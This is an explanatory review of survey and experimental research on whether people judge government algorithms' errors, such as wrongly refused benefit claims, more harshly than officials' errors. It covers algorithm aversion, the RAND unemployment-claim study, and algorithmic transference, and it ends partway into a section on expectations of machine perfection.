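# Do people hold government AI to a stricter standard of error than human officials?

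## What counts as a different error standard, and how can it be measured?

Public bodies in many countries use automated systems to decide, or help decide, matters that officials once settled alone. These systems include any software, from a fixed set of rules to machine learning, that makes or recommends a decision about a person. They assess welfare claims, pick out claims for fraud checks, score defendants for judges deciding on release before trial, and process permit applications. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) cites a 2020 survey of 142 US federal agencies in which 45% were using machine learning or planning to. It also quotes an Australian agency that reported processing 1.3 million unemployment claims in 55 days, a volume that normally took two and a half years. Officials make mistakes in this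 work too, and the measured error rate of the staff who now do a task is its human baseline. Experiments and surveys can test whether citizens forgive a machine the mistakes they would forgive an official, but the answer depends a good deal on what the researcher asks.

A person's error standard is how many errors, and of what kind, they will tolerate from a decision-maker before rejecting or condemning it. Suppose someone who qualifies for a benefit sends the right papers but is refused because a payslip was misread. The letter, the delay and the lost money are the same whether a clerk or software misread it. What would show that people apply a stricter standard to the software?

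### Reaction, demand and preference

Researchers have taken three different responses as signs of a double standard, and each needs its own measure. People might judge the software's refusal more harshly than a clerk's once they learn of it. They might insist beforehand that software make fewer wrong refusals than clerks do. Or they might prefer a clerk even when clerks and software make equally many wrong refusals.

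Researchers usually measure the harsher reaction with a vignette experiment, a survey in which random groups read the same story with one detail changed. Half the respondents read that a clerk refused the claim, and half that a program did. Everyone then rates, for example, how serious the mistake is or how angry it makes them. Because respondents are assigned at random, a gap between the two average ratings comes from the change of decision-maker. This gap is called the algorithmic penalty. A weakness of the method here is that the story fixes the error but not what readers infer from it. A reader may suppose that the clerk slipped once but that the program will refuse every applicant with the same kind of payslip, and so condemn the program for more refusals than the story contains.

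To learn what error rate people demand in advance, researchers have to ask for a number. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* describes an informal poll of staff in a Danish hospital's radiology department, taken at a morning conference in February 2022. They were asked how often it is acceptable for radiologists and radiographers to make mistakes when reporting on knee arthritis, and how often it is acceptable for AI. The 44 people in the analysis allowed humans an average error rate of 11.3% and AI 6.8%, though some were setting the standard for their own profession. Swedish women interviewed for *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* made the same distinction. They were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist, because humans make mistakes, whereas most expected healthcare technology not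 to. Both studies are about medicine, so we can't assume their results apply to a benefits office.

A study can measure whether people prefer humans at equal performance only if it shows respondents equal performance. Dong and colleagues did this in a UK study of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. Respondents marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). When the program was no faster than the public servant and made no more wrong rejections, the average answer was 45.4, a slight lean towards the public servant.

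A conjoint experiment measures the same preference through repeated choices. Respondents choose between two profiles whose features vary at random, and their choices show how much each feature matters to them. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, showed each of about 9,000 Americans ten pairs of decision-makers. Some respondents chose who should decide on release before trial, and others chose who should approve bank loans. The error rates came from the same range for humans and algorithms, so neither had an advantage on average. When a pair included one human and one algorithm, the human's chance of being chosen was 7.6 percentage points higher in the pretrial scenario and 4.3 points higher in the bank scenario.

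These responses may not occur together. Someone may prefer a clerk because a clerk can listen to an explanation, yet be no angrier at a program's mistake than at a clerk's. Someone else may welcome software for its speed but turn against it after the first wrong refusal.

The field's main term, "algorithm aversion", hides the difference. It goes back to work on forecasting by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) and means preferring a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better, in particular after seeing the algorithm err. *Algorithm aversion*, an encyclopaedia entry from the German research institute bidt, traces how a definition tied to witnessed mistakes widened to include almost any biased evaluation of an algorithm. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) collects two dozen definitions, which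 disagree on whether the algorithm must be better and whether people must have seen it fail. The paper's own strict definition covers only people who know that the algorithm is superior and decline it anyway. In its laboratory experiment, the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the human expert 60%, and success paid four euros. Every choice of the expert counted as aversion, and participants did not have to witness an error. A headline about "algorithm aversion" may therefore have nothing to do with how people respond to mistakes.

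### Wrong refusals and wrong payments

An error standard covers the kinds of error as well as their number. Software that screens claims for ineligible applicants can refuse someone who qualifies, which is a false positive because the software flagged a problem that did not exist. It can also pay someone who does not qualify, which is a false negative.

A made-up example shows why this matters for measurement. Of 1,000 claims, 900 are valid. The software refuses 45 valid claims and pays 20 invalid ones. Clerks handling the same claims refuse 10 valid ones and pay 55 invalid ones. Both make 65 mistakes, an error rate of 6.5%. A respondent who condemns the software need not have a double standard. She may think a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful payment, whoever makes it, and the software makes more wrongful refusals. An experiment that holds performance equal therefore has to match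 the software and the clerks on each kind of error, not just on the total.

Which error counts as a false positive or a false negative also depends on the system's purpose. A hiring tool looks for suitable applicants, so rejecting a good one is a false negative, although that applicant is in roughly the same position as the refused claimant. Wording can skew the results too. In the pretrial scenario, Bansak and Paulson presented wrongful releases as a "crime rate" and wrongful detentions as "false positives". Respondents gave the crime rate the most weight, and the researchers acknowledge that the label may have contributed.

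### A stricter standard or a lower opinion

Suppose two people both oppose letting software decide benefit claims. The first tolerates up to ten wrong refusals per hundred eligible applicants from either clerks or software, but she believes clerks make eight and software makes fifteen. The second believes both make eight, but he tolerates up to ten from clerks and only five from software. The two would give the same answers if asked whether they accept each decision-maker, even though only the second has a double standard.

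A person accepts a decision-maker when the error rate she expects, *e*, is no higher than the rate she will tolerate, *t*. She may therefore reject a machine because she holds it to a stricter standard (a lower *t*) or because she has a poor opinion of it (a higher *e*). Her choice shows only which of the two rates is larger. The reason for rejecting it matters because good evidence about error rates should sway someone with a poor opinion of machines but may not sway someone with a stricter standard.

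One way to test for a stricter standard is to tell respondents the error rates and measure how much support each decision-maker loses as its errors increase. If people held algorithms to a stricter standard, one more percentage point of wrongful detentions should reduce support for an algorithm more than for a judge. Bansak and Paulson did not find this. When respondents compared humans directly with algorithms, errors reduced support for both by virtually the same amount. When they compared algorithms only with algorithms, and humans only with humans, most errors reduced support slightly less for the algorithms.

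The preference for humans in that study instead followed respondents' beliefs about whether humans or algorithms perform better. In the pretrial scenario, about 40% of respondents thought that human decision-makers in the real world are both fairer and better at keeping crime down, and this group chose the human 63% of the time. About a third thought the same of algorithms, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. This suggests a difference of opinion about performance, but the evidence is not conclusive, because the analysis was not preregistered and people who dislike algorithms for other reasons may say that algorithms perform badly.

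People can give errors the same weight for algorithms and humans and still prefer humans by a fixed amount, which can always be expressed as a difference in error rates. In the pretrial scenario, the crime rate had to be about 8 points lower under an algorithm than under an otherwise identical human for people to favour the two equally. In a sense, people therefore demand a lower error rate from algorithms, but this does not show that they find the algorithm's errors less tolerable. The 8 points measure a general preference for humans, which may rest on beliefs about performance, a wish for human judgement or something else.

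Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, used a more direct method, asking for *e* and *t* separately. Interviewers questioned a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany. One item asked respondents to imagine 100 offenders who are not at risk of reoffending, then say how many a computer program would mistakenly class as a risk and how many such mistakes, at most, would be acceptable. A random half of the sample answered about human experts instead. People expected algorithms to get roughly 20 to 30 cases in 100 wrong and were willing to accept 5 to 7.

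That gap does not appear to be specific to algorithms, because neither expected nor acceptable error rates differed consistently between the group asked about algorithms and the group asked about experts. The German respondents were strict with both. Only one of the three tasks compared, predicting reoffending, is typical government work; the others concerned job applications and healthy living. Asking for a tolerable error rate also doesn't fully separate people's standards from their expectations. People who expected more errors also accepted more, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.43, so some respondents probably named the rate they thought was achievable.

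A study can't show whether people hold AI to a different error standard unless it also tests how they judge human error. Dong and colleagues also ran a conjoint experiment in the United States in which both options were always AI programs, described relative to public servants who wrongly reject 30% of claims. Each 1% rise in wrong rejections above that baseline cut a program's chance of selection by about 1.1 percentage points, while each 1% cut in waiting time added only 0.2. Accuracy therefore counted for more than speed, but because neither option was a human official, the experiment could not show whether accuracy matters more for AI than for humans.

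### Fairness, legitimacy and the order of questions

Most research on public attitudes to AI was not designed to answer these questions. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies, of which nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% on survey experiments; 21 dealt with public administration. They criticize researchers for using perception, attitude, acceptance and trust interchangeably, though the terms mean different things. Polls showing that most people distrust government AI usually don't measure how much those people trust the officials it would replace, let alone how they think either should be judged after a mistake.

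Experiments on government often also measure procedural fairness and perceived legitimacy. Procedural fairness is whether people think a decision was reached fairly, whatever the result. Perceived legitimacy is their belief that an authority has the right to decide and that its decisions should be accepted, even unfavourable ones. Both can vary independently of errors. A claimant may think it fair that software applies one rule to everyone and still be furious that it misread her payslip. Another may accept that his claim was correctly refused but believe a program had no right to make the decision.

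*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) illustrates the approach. Its experiment compared decisions by EU politicians, decisions by an automated system, and decisions that the system suggested and politicians passed. It measured three parts of legitimacy: whether citizens have a say, whether the process is sound, and whether the results are good. Because the experiment involved no errors, a low score for the automated system would be a finding about authority.

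The order of questions can also change the answers. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a YouGov survey of 11,000 people in several European countries, which found that AI seems less problematic to people who have first thought about human shortcomings. The Danish radiology staff all answered about humans before they answered about AI. Vignette experiments avoid this problem by giving each respondent only one decision-maker to rate, but each respondent then makes an unstated comparison, and people rating a program may be comparing it with a clerk who never makes mistakes.

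### Citizens are not customers

Much of the evidence on people and algorithms comes from markets, where people can compare prices and go elsewhere. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* reports an experiment in which 61% of respondents chose the algorithm when it offered a lower cost or a greater benefit, compared with 43% when it only matched the human. Price mattered more to respondents than accuracy or speed.

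A benefit claimant is offered no such bargain and can't apply to another ministry instead. Citizens do care what systems cost, but mostly as taxpayers. Laszlo Horvath and colleagues asked 2,143 people in the UK about using AI to process visas and parking permits. Cost and accuracy mattered more to them than human involvement, according to the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*.

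Dong and colleagues warn that people who lose trust in a welfare system may not apply, for fear of being falsely accused of fraud. Unlike a firm, which loses sales when it drives customers away, an agency that drives away eligible claimants receives fewer claims, and that drop may be mistaken for a saving.

It therefore matters whose error standard a study measures. A sample that mirrors the whole population consists mostly of people who will never have a benefit claim refused. In the UK study, people on Universal Credit were on average 5.7 points less willing than others to let AI decide, across 20 combinations of speed and accuracy. Those not on the benefit overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, even when offered money for a close guess.

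## Do people judge the same mistake more harshly when a machine makes it?

Much of the research on how people respond to machine error builds on the forecasting experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name. Dietvorst and colleagues ran five of them, with about 2,400 participants. In three, participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done on their course, using details such as test scores and work experience. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The researchers also built a statistical model for each task, and it was more accurate than the participants in every experiment. People's forecasts contained 15 to 29% more error than the model's in the student task and 90 to 97% more in the airline task.

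Four of the experiments compared the same four groups. One group saw how far off a person's practice forecasts were (usually their own), another saw this for the model's forecasts, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the person's forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. In the first experiment, the bonus was a dollar for every forecast within five percentiles of the student's true position.

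People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Watching a person make forecasts did not significantly reduce bets on that person, although the person's mistakes were usually larger. Of the participants who watched both, 83% saw the model do better, but the group as a whole was still less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. Confidence followed a similar pattern. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among people who had watched only the model. Seeing a person's forecasts significantly lowered confidence in that person in only one of the four experiments.

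The paper describes this as losing confidence faster after "the same mistake", but the design did not make the mistakes equal. Among people in the first experiment who saw both the model's results and their own, the model missed by 23 percentiles on average and the participants by 27. The researchers had also introduced the model as sophisticated, and people who had not seen it perform trusted it more than they trusted themselves. Seeing it typically miss by 23 percentiles may simply have led people to expect larger errors from it. That can't be the whole explanation, because most people who ended up equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human.

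*To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) describes an experiment by Prahl and Van Swol (2017) in which participants made 14 forecasts, such as how long a surgical operation would last, with advice from either a computer or a person. The advice was good until the sixth forecast, when everyone received the same bad advice. After that, participants with a computer adviser cut their use of the advice more sharply than those with a human adviser.

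Betting on a forecast is still very different from judging a decision by the state. Participants in the forecasting studies picked their own forecaster, a bad forecast cost them a dollar or so, and they had no right to an accurate one. A benefit claimant can't choose who decides her claim, and a wrong refusal costs her money the law entitles her to. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a research summary for policymakers, separates people who must decide whether to follow advice from bystanders who only evaluate it. Participants in the forecasting studies were deciding. A citizen who reads about a wrongful refusal is a bystander, and the claimant is neither, since she has to live with a decision she had no say in. The forecasting studies may be some evidence of how a caseworker would treat a tool that advises her, but they are weak evidence of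 how the public would judge the agency she works for.

### A wrongful rejection by a person or a program

Renier and colleagues came closer to that situation with a vignette experiment. They recruited 880 people online from Ireland, the UK and the US, and analysed the answers of the 709 who passed their checks. Each participant read about John, who had been wrongly rejected for a job or a mortgage by either a human or an algorithm, and then rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

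| Average reaction, 1 to 5 | Algorithm made the mistake | Human made the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the mistake | 2.59 | 2.81 |
| Negative emotions, such as anger | 3.21 | 3.04 |
| Blaming the decision-maker | 3.38 | 3.81 |
| Holding the decision-maker accountable | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Forgiving the decision-maker | 2.47 | 2.75 |
| Stop using the algorithm, or fire the human | 3.38 | 2.44 |

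Participants found the algorithm's mistake less acceptable, but they blamed the algorithm less for it. Researchers often express such gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers; by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On that scale the gap in acceptance is about 0.35 and the gap in negative emotions about 0.2. The gap in emotions became only marginally significant when the researchers controlled for how much participants liked and used new technology. The gaps in blame and accountability are larger, at about 0.6 and 0.85, and there it was the human who came off worse. So anyone who measured only blame would conclude that people are more lenient with machines. (Whether they shift the blame to the organisation behind the machine is a separate matter.)

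The last row of the table also shows a big difference, but it compares firing a recruiter with switching off a program. People may be more reluctant to fire the recruiter because that takes away someone's livelihood, even if they judge the mistake just as harshly.

Participants in the study read about only one mistake, but when the researchers asked how often the decision-maker made such mistakes, they guessed an average of 31% of all decisions, with the human and algorithm versions combined.

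Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, dealt with this problem by showing 179 American participants a series of decisions and their outcomes. Each participant saw ten loan applicants, with a prediction of whether each applicant would repay. Half the participants believed the predictions came from a credit analyst, and half believed they came from a statistical model. Four of the ten predictions were wrong, each predicting default for an applicant who repaid. In one version the four errors fell equally on men and women, and in the other they all fell on women.

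Before the first error, participants rated the analyst and the model about equally. After it, ratings of both fell, but the model's fell further, leaving gaps of *d* = 0.34 to 0.40 in accuracy, fairness and trust. At the end, participants rated the model as less accurate than the analyst (0.27), less fair (0.33) and harder to understand (0.41), although the predictions and the information about applicants were the same. They were also less willing to see their own bank use the model (0.53).

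That is the clearest sign in these experiments that an error itself triggers the penalty, but most of the effect came from the biased version. When the first error was part of a pattern of errors against women, the model's accuracy rating fell 0.71 standard deviations further than the analyst's. When the errors affected both sexes, the model's rating still fell slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only about 45 people in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. In written comments, eleven people praised the analyst and two praised the model. Two of those who had seen the analyst misjudge only women called the analyst fair.

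John's employer and bank, and the lender in the loan study, were all private, so these numbers may not carry over to a benefits agency.

### A wrongly denied unemployment claim

RAND, an American research organisation, directly tested how people judge a public body's mistake. *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) surveyed a representative sample of 5,000 Americans. Everyone read two scenarios in the same order and, for each one, was randomly assigned a version in which either an AI algorithm or human staff had handled the case.

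In the first scenario, a "well-known organization" turns down a highly qualified job applicant after assessing a CV and a video interview. Readers can't tell whether the organisation is public or private, and the rejection isn't necessarily a mistake, because good candidates often lose out. Among people who read about an algorithm, 65.3% called the process unfair, compared with 23.4% of those who read about human-resources staff.

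In the second scenario, a US state agency denies an eligible applicant's unemployment insurance claim because its fraud check wrongly flagged the claim as potentially fraudulent (a false positive). When an algorithm had flagged the claim, 70% called the process unfair, compared with 41.5% when officials had, an algorithmic penalty of 28 percentage points.

The fixed order of the scenarios inflated that figure, because people who had just read about an algorithm rejecting the job applicant judged the second algorithm more severely. This was an early hint of algorithmic transference, the tendency to generalise from one algorithm's failure to others. Among people who had first read about human recruiters, 65.4% called the fraud check unfair when an algorithm did it and 40.5% when officials did. That 25-point gap is the better estimate of how people judge a single case. Before allowing for the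 order of the scenarios, the gap was 25 points among Hispanic and non-white respondents and 31 points among white respondents.

RAND asked whether the process was fair, and the penalty for using an algorithm was larger in the scenario with no clear mistake, so the 25 points shouldn't be read as the extra anger that a machine's mistake provokes. In the ambiguous job rejection, 23% called the human process unfair and 65% called the algorithm's process unfair. In the plainly wrongful denial, those shares were 42% and 70%. The scenarios also differ in other ways. For example, being assessed by software in a video interview may put people off more than a fraud check does. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the mistake, but it suggests that many respondents objected to the algorithm even when it had made no clear error.

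At least some of the penalty may reflect a lower opinion of algorithms' accuracy rather than a stricter standard for them. After reading about the unemployment claim, 72% of the algorithm group agreed that the process might lead to too many incorrect decisions, compared with 56% of the group that read about officials. The two groups were therefore assuming different error rates when they judged the same denial. Suspicion of bias played little part, since 47% thought the algorithm might be biased against certain groups and 44% thought the officials might be, and the difference was not statistically significant.

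The wording may also have helped the officials. In one version "the AI algorithm flagged" the claim, and in the other the flag came from "the agency's application review process". The second phrase suggests several people and some care, and it doesn't show an individual official making the mistake. The gap might have been smaller if a named caseworker had misread the file.

RAND also asked people what they would do if the same thing happened to them. Among respondents who considered the handling of the unemployment claim unfair, 87% said they would probably file a complaint or appeal against the algorithm's decision, compared with 80% for the officials' decision. They were also somewhat more willing to join a class action over the algorithm's decision (61% against 56%) and less inclined to do nothing (24% against 33%). Willingness to file an individual lawsuit hardly differed, at 43% and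 41%. In the job scenario, only willingness to join a class action differed significantly. These results give little support to some legal scholars' worry that victims of an algorithm's mistake will not know whom to challenge and will give up.

These differences are much smaller than the gap in perceived fairness. They also leave out everyone who considered the process fair, so the groups are no longer random. People called the algorithm unfair more readily, so those who called the officials unfair may have been unusually ready to complain about anything. Answering a survey is also easier than filing an appeal, so people may not do what they said they would.

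### Higher stakes

A government decision can take away someone's income or liberty, so it matters whether resistance to algorithms grows with the stakes. Filiz and colleagues tested this in their German laboratory experiment, in which 143 students each acted as a business owner choosing whether a human expert or a more reliable algorithm should carry out one of six services. Three of the services could have grave consequences: driving passengers, evaluating MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. The others were matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather.

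In the serious scenarios, 49% of students chose the less reliable human, compared with 29% in the trivial ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would think harder about serious decisions and notice that the algorithm was better. For each extra point of seriousness on a scale from 0 to 10, the probability of choosing the algorithm fell by about 4 percentage points. Resistance to the algorithm was strongest in the scenario nearest to government work, which involved criminal case files, where 12 of 22 students chose the human lawyers. But 22 business-minded students in a laboratory provide very little evidence about justice ministries, and they chose in advance, so the experiment didn't measure how they would react to a mistake.

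Renier and colleagues varied the consequences of a mistake that had already happened. A more serious outcome for John made people less accepting and more upset whether a human or an algorithm had rejected him, but it did not widen the gap between the two. This finding and the German one can both be right, because the German experiment compared different tasks, and people may think that reading a criminal file needs a kind of judgement that a weather forecast doesn't. Renier and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only how serious the consequences were. On this evidence, high stakes may make people reluctant to hand a decision to a machine without making them any harsher on its mistakes relative to a human's.

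### Where the penalty disappears

Some well-designed experiments find no extra penalty for machines. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked 349 people in the UK to judge whether each of five answers to economics questions was correct, and paid them 50 pence for every accurate judgement. Everyone saw the same answers, two of which were wrong. Some participants learned that the answers came from academic economists, others that they came from AI chatbots, and a control group learned nothing about the source.

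Participants did not rate the chatbots lower than the economists. On questions that called for judgement, where Antoniou had predicted a bias, the difference between the two was not significant. On questions with a clear mathematical answer, a formal test showed that any difference was smaller than 1.5 points on a scale from −5 to +5. That margin is fairly wide, but the estimates showed no sign of aversion to chatbots. The experiment was preregistered, which makes the null result more credible.

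It doesn't contradict the loan study, though, because Antoniou's participants received no feedback until the end and so never reacted to a known mistake. The loan study's participants also rated human and machine alike until they saw the first error. Both experiments fit the idea that people can start out neutral and turn against a machine when it fails. RAND's job scenario fits less well, because it showed a large penalty without any clear mistake. Perhaps people start out neutral about a chatbot's economics but hostile to an algorithm that decides who gets a job.

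Bansak and Paulson's experiment on release before trial, a setting closer to government, found that additional errors reduced support for algorithms and humans by about the same amount. Its respondents saw error rates, while RAND's read a story about one claimant and could only guess how often the mistake happened. If readers of a story assume that the machine keeps making the same mistake, stating the error rate should shrink the penalty, which fits the difference between the two studies. This isn't proof, because the studies also asked different things, and choosing between two decision-makers on paper may provoke less feeling than reading about an honest claimant accused of fraud.

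### How large the penalty is, and how much of the evidence concerns government

In these experiments, people who learn of a particular mistake consistently rate it as less acceptable and less fair when a machine made it. The difference is usually small to medium, at roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, though the 25-point gap in RAND's unemployment scenario converts to about 0.55. However, people blame the machine less than the human, and in some experiments where they don't know of an error or can see the error rates, they don't judge the machine more harshly.

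*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis that pools 440 effects from more than 76,000 participants in consumer research, finds an average aversion to AI of 0.21. An effect of that size means that if you picked at random one person who had rated an AI and one who had rated a human, the AI would get the lower rating about 56% of the time. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, finds that people preferred AI (0.27) where they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and preferred humans (0.50) everywhere else. A public body could meet both reactions, since checking a claim against tax records needs little personal treatment, while assessing a disability needs a great deal.

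Neither meta-analysis measures reactions to mistakes specifically. Most of the pooled studies ask what people think of AI in general or whether they would use it, so an agency can't use the averages to predict how the public will respond to a wrongful denial. *Not all AI is created equal* finds that aversion has declined over two decades and approached zero in the most recent years, especially in judgements of performance, and that it is weaker in more realistic studies. The experiments above that hold a mistake constant date from 2017 to 2023, so their penalties may be larger than the same stories would produce today. But the penalty could also grow as people come to trust AI more. In the forecasting studies, people trusted the model most before they had seen it fail, and a public that expects more of machines has more trust to lose when one of them gets something badly wrong.

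Most experiments that attribute the same mistake to a human or a machine concern forecasting advice, private hiring or bank lending rather than government. RAND's unemployment scenario is the exception, but it covers only one country, one agency and one kind of error. All the wrongful decisions in these vignettes go against the applicant: a lost job, a refused mortgage, a false prediction of default or a denied benefit. None of the experiments measures how people react when a machine pays someone who doesn't qualify. That error costs taxpayers money and leaves no sympathetic victim, and people might well judge an official more harshly than a machine for making it.

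## Why might a machine's mistake weigh more, and spread further?

When people react more strongly to a machine's mistake than to an official's, they may mind the mistake itself more or infer more from it. For example, someone who learns that software misread a payslip may conclude that it misreads payslips every day, or that another state's software does too. Researchers have proposed both kinds of explanation. Some imply that the stronger reaction will weaken as people get used to automated systems, and others that it will last.

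*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists five main mechanisms behind the aversion: a wish to decide for oneself, moral or emotional discomfort with being judged by an algorithm, a belief that certain experts know things an algorithm can't, ignorance of why algorithms perform well, and "asymmetrical forgiveness", a stronger reaction to an algorithm's error than to a human's. The first four can put people off an algorithm that has never made a mistake. The fifth concerns errors, but it describes the stronger reaction without explaining why people have it.

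They suggest that some forgiveness of humans comes from necessity, because people often have to go back to the human who let them down, as a patient with a new illness has to see a doctor again after a misdiagnosis. This reason is weaker in a benefits office, because the claimant has to go back to the agency whether a person or a machine made the mistake.

### From one agency's algorithm to another's

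In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) studied what people infer about other decision-makers from one failure. They ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants in total, filing their plans before collecting the data. The studies describe failures in public services, so we don't have to extrapolate from business or medicine.

In the basic design, participants read that either an algorithm or a person working for one public body had made a serious mistake. They then rated how likely a different algorithm, or a different person, was to make such mistakes for another public body, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). Earlier experiments had measured whether people still trusted an algorithm after it failed, while these measured what people then thought of a different algorithm.

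The first study used a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state of Arkansas cut from 56 hours a week to 32. An algorithm had made the cut, but half the participants read that a person had. Participants then rated how likely wrong calculations were in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 among those who had read about the algorithm and 4.84 among those who had read about the person (*d* = 0.36). In the second study, a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans read about errors in the UK's Universal Credit and then judged social security calculations in Arkansas. The gap was almost the same, with an average of 4.81 for those who had read about an algorithm and 4.30 for those who had read about a person (*d* = 0.35).

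The 202 participants in the third study worked or had trained in computing and high technology. They read about Michigan, which had wrongly accused residents of unemployment fraud (false positives), and then judged fraud checks in their own state. Their gap was 0.34, so technical experience doesn't seem to have stopped them from generalising.

None of the studies included a group that read about no failure. People who already believed that algorithms were worse at calculating benefits would have given the same answers without transferring anything from one algorithm to another. In some later studies, Longoni and colleagues tried to give people the same expectations by telling everyone that 35 to 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate. The gap remained (5.44 against 4.77 in a study of 502 people, 0.55). But the stated error rate covered all calculations, so participants could still suppose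 that algorithms made most of the errors.

The comparison with "a person" is also a little odd. Software can plausibly calculate benefits for a whole country, but in the human version of the Universal Credit story, a single employee does this and pushes people into poverty. Readers may well have seen this employee as a rare exception. An additional study of 299 people partly addresses this problem by including a third group, who read about a failure by a company. This group rated the chance that another company would fail at 4.21, compared with ratings of 4.46 for another person and 5.14 for another algorithm. People were therefore reluctant to generalise even from an organisation, as long as they thought humans ran it.

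### Why the failure spreads

Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as an out-group, meaning a group they don't belong to. People tend to think that members of an out-group are much alike, and so to treat one member's behaviour as typical of the rest. When 300 people rated how far they belonged to the same group as various decision-makers in government, they gave humans 5.34 out of 7 and algorithms 1.86, as one would expect. A more useful finding comes from the study of 502 people, who rated algorithms doing government work as more similar to each other than people doing the same work (5.60 against 4.46).

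In a statistical analysis, perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected mistakes. Neither scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge nor beliefs about whether the cause of the failure was internal or external made a difference to the gap. However, participants rated similarity after they had predicted the second failure, so someone who had just said that Arkansas's algorithm would fail like Michigan's may have called the two alike to be consistent.

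A further study of 403 people avoids this problem by changing how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants read that different states use different contractors, and that their algorithms therefore "share very few similarities". In this group, the expected likelihood of mistakes was 4.64 for another algorithm and 4.45 for another person, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the message, the figures were 5.28 and 4.39. This is the best evidence for the out-group explanation, although the message came close to telling participants not to generalise. It would also be untrue of two agencies that had bought the same product. (Whether it is rational to generalise depends partly on how much the systems really have in common.)

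Longoni and colleagues also take this result as evidence against the idea that people hold algorithms to higher standards, because a higher standard should have produced a gap with or without the message. That conclusion goes too far, because they asked how likely the second algorithm was to make mistakes (the expected error rate, *e*), not how many mistakes people would tolerate (*t*). In algorithmic transference, a low opinion of one system spreads to many, which can happen whether a person's standard for machines is strict or lenient.

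### Adding an official

Another of the studies tested whether human oversight stops people from expecting one state's algorithm to fail because another's did. Its 304 participants read that a state review had found most of Michigan's disability benefit calculations to be wrong, and then judged a plan for Ohio. Participants who read that an algorithm had made Michigan's calculations and would make Ohio's rated the likelihood of mistakes in Ohio at 5.39, while those who read the same about a person rated it at 4.60. A third group read that Michigan's algorithm had failed, but that Ohio's would only make a first calculation and a person would make the final decision. They rated the likelihood at 4.30, which was not significantly different from the rating for a person alone.

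The study's wording favoured oversight, as the third group read that the arrangement would "enhance and augment" human intelligence, while the group judging the algorithm alone read that the algorithm would "replace" it. The official in Ohio also made the final decision on every claim, a much stronger role than spot-checking or signing off a list. The oversight in the story had not yet failed, so the study can't show how people would react if the official approved a wrong decision.

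### Applying for help and trusting the agency

In three studies, participants read about a failure elsewhere. They then rated how likely they would be to apply for a service if they needed it and their own state used an algorithm, or a person, to handle claims. On this scale, a higher number means *less* likely to apply.

| Service and participants | Expected mistakes: algorithm / person | Reluctance to apply: algorithm / person |
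|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, 299 people representative of the US | 5.32 / 4.77 | 3.15 / 2.63 |
| Cash aid for poor families, 201 parents or expectant parents | 5.24 / 4.24 | 3.97 / 2.93 |
| Consumer protection, 200 people | 5.32 / 4.40 | 4.36 / 3.56 |

The differences in reluctance are equivalent to *d* = 0.27, 0.55 and 0.52, but they don't mean that most people would give up. After reading about a failed algorithm, the average person still leaned towards applying for disability benefits and was close to neutral about family aid. The average fell on the unlikely side of the scale's midpoint (4) only for consumer protection. It is also easier to decline a benefit in a survey than when you need the money for rent.

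Longoni and colleagues present the drop in applications as a consequence of transference, but their figures suggest that transference explains the smaller part of it. Expected mistakes accounted for only about a quarter to 30% of the extra reluctance in each study. The studies can't rule out that the rest was simply a dislike of dealing with an algorithm, because every group had read about a failure.

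The largest effect came from a policing study of 200 people. Participants read that an algorithm or a person working for a county police department had failed to monitor and prevent child abuse. They then rated how much they would trust the Rhode Island police if that force used an algorithm or a person for the task. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the force with the algorithm and 4.02 for the force with the person, a difference of more than one standard deviation. Again, participants' expectation of mistakes accounted for only about a quarter of the difference. The question concerned one force doing one very sensitive job, so the result doesn't measure trust in government generally.

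### Expecting perfection

Transference explains why a failure spreads, but not why the first failure should count for more. A common explanation is that people expect machines to be almost perfect, so a program's mistake shocks them, whereas a clerk's mistake confirms what they already believed about clerks.

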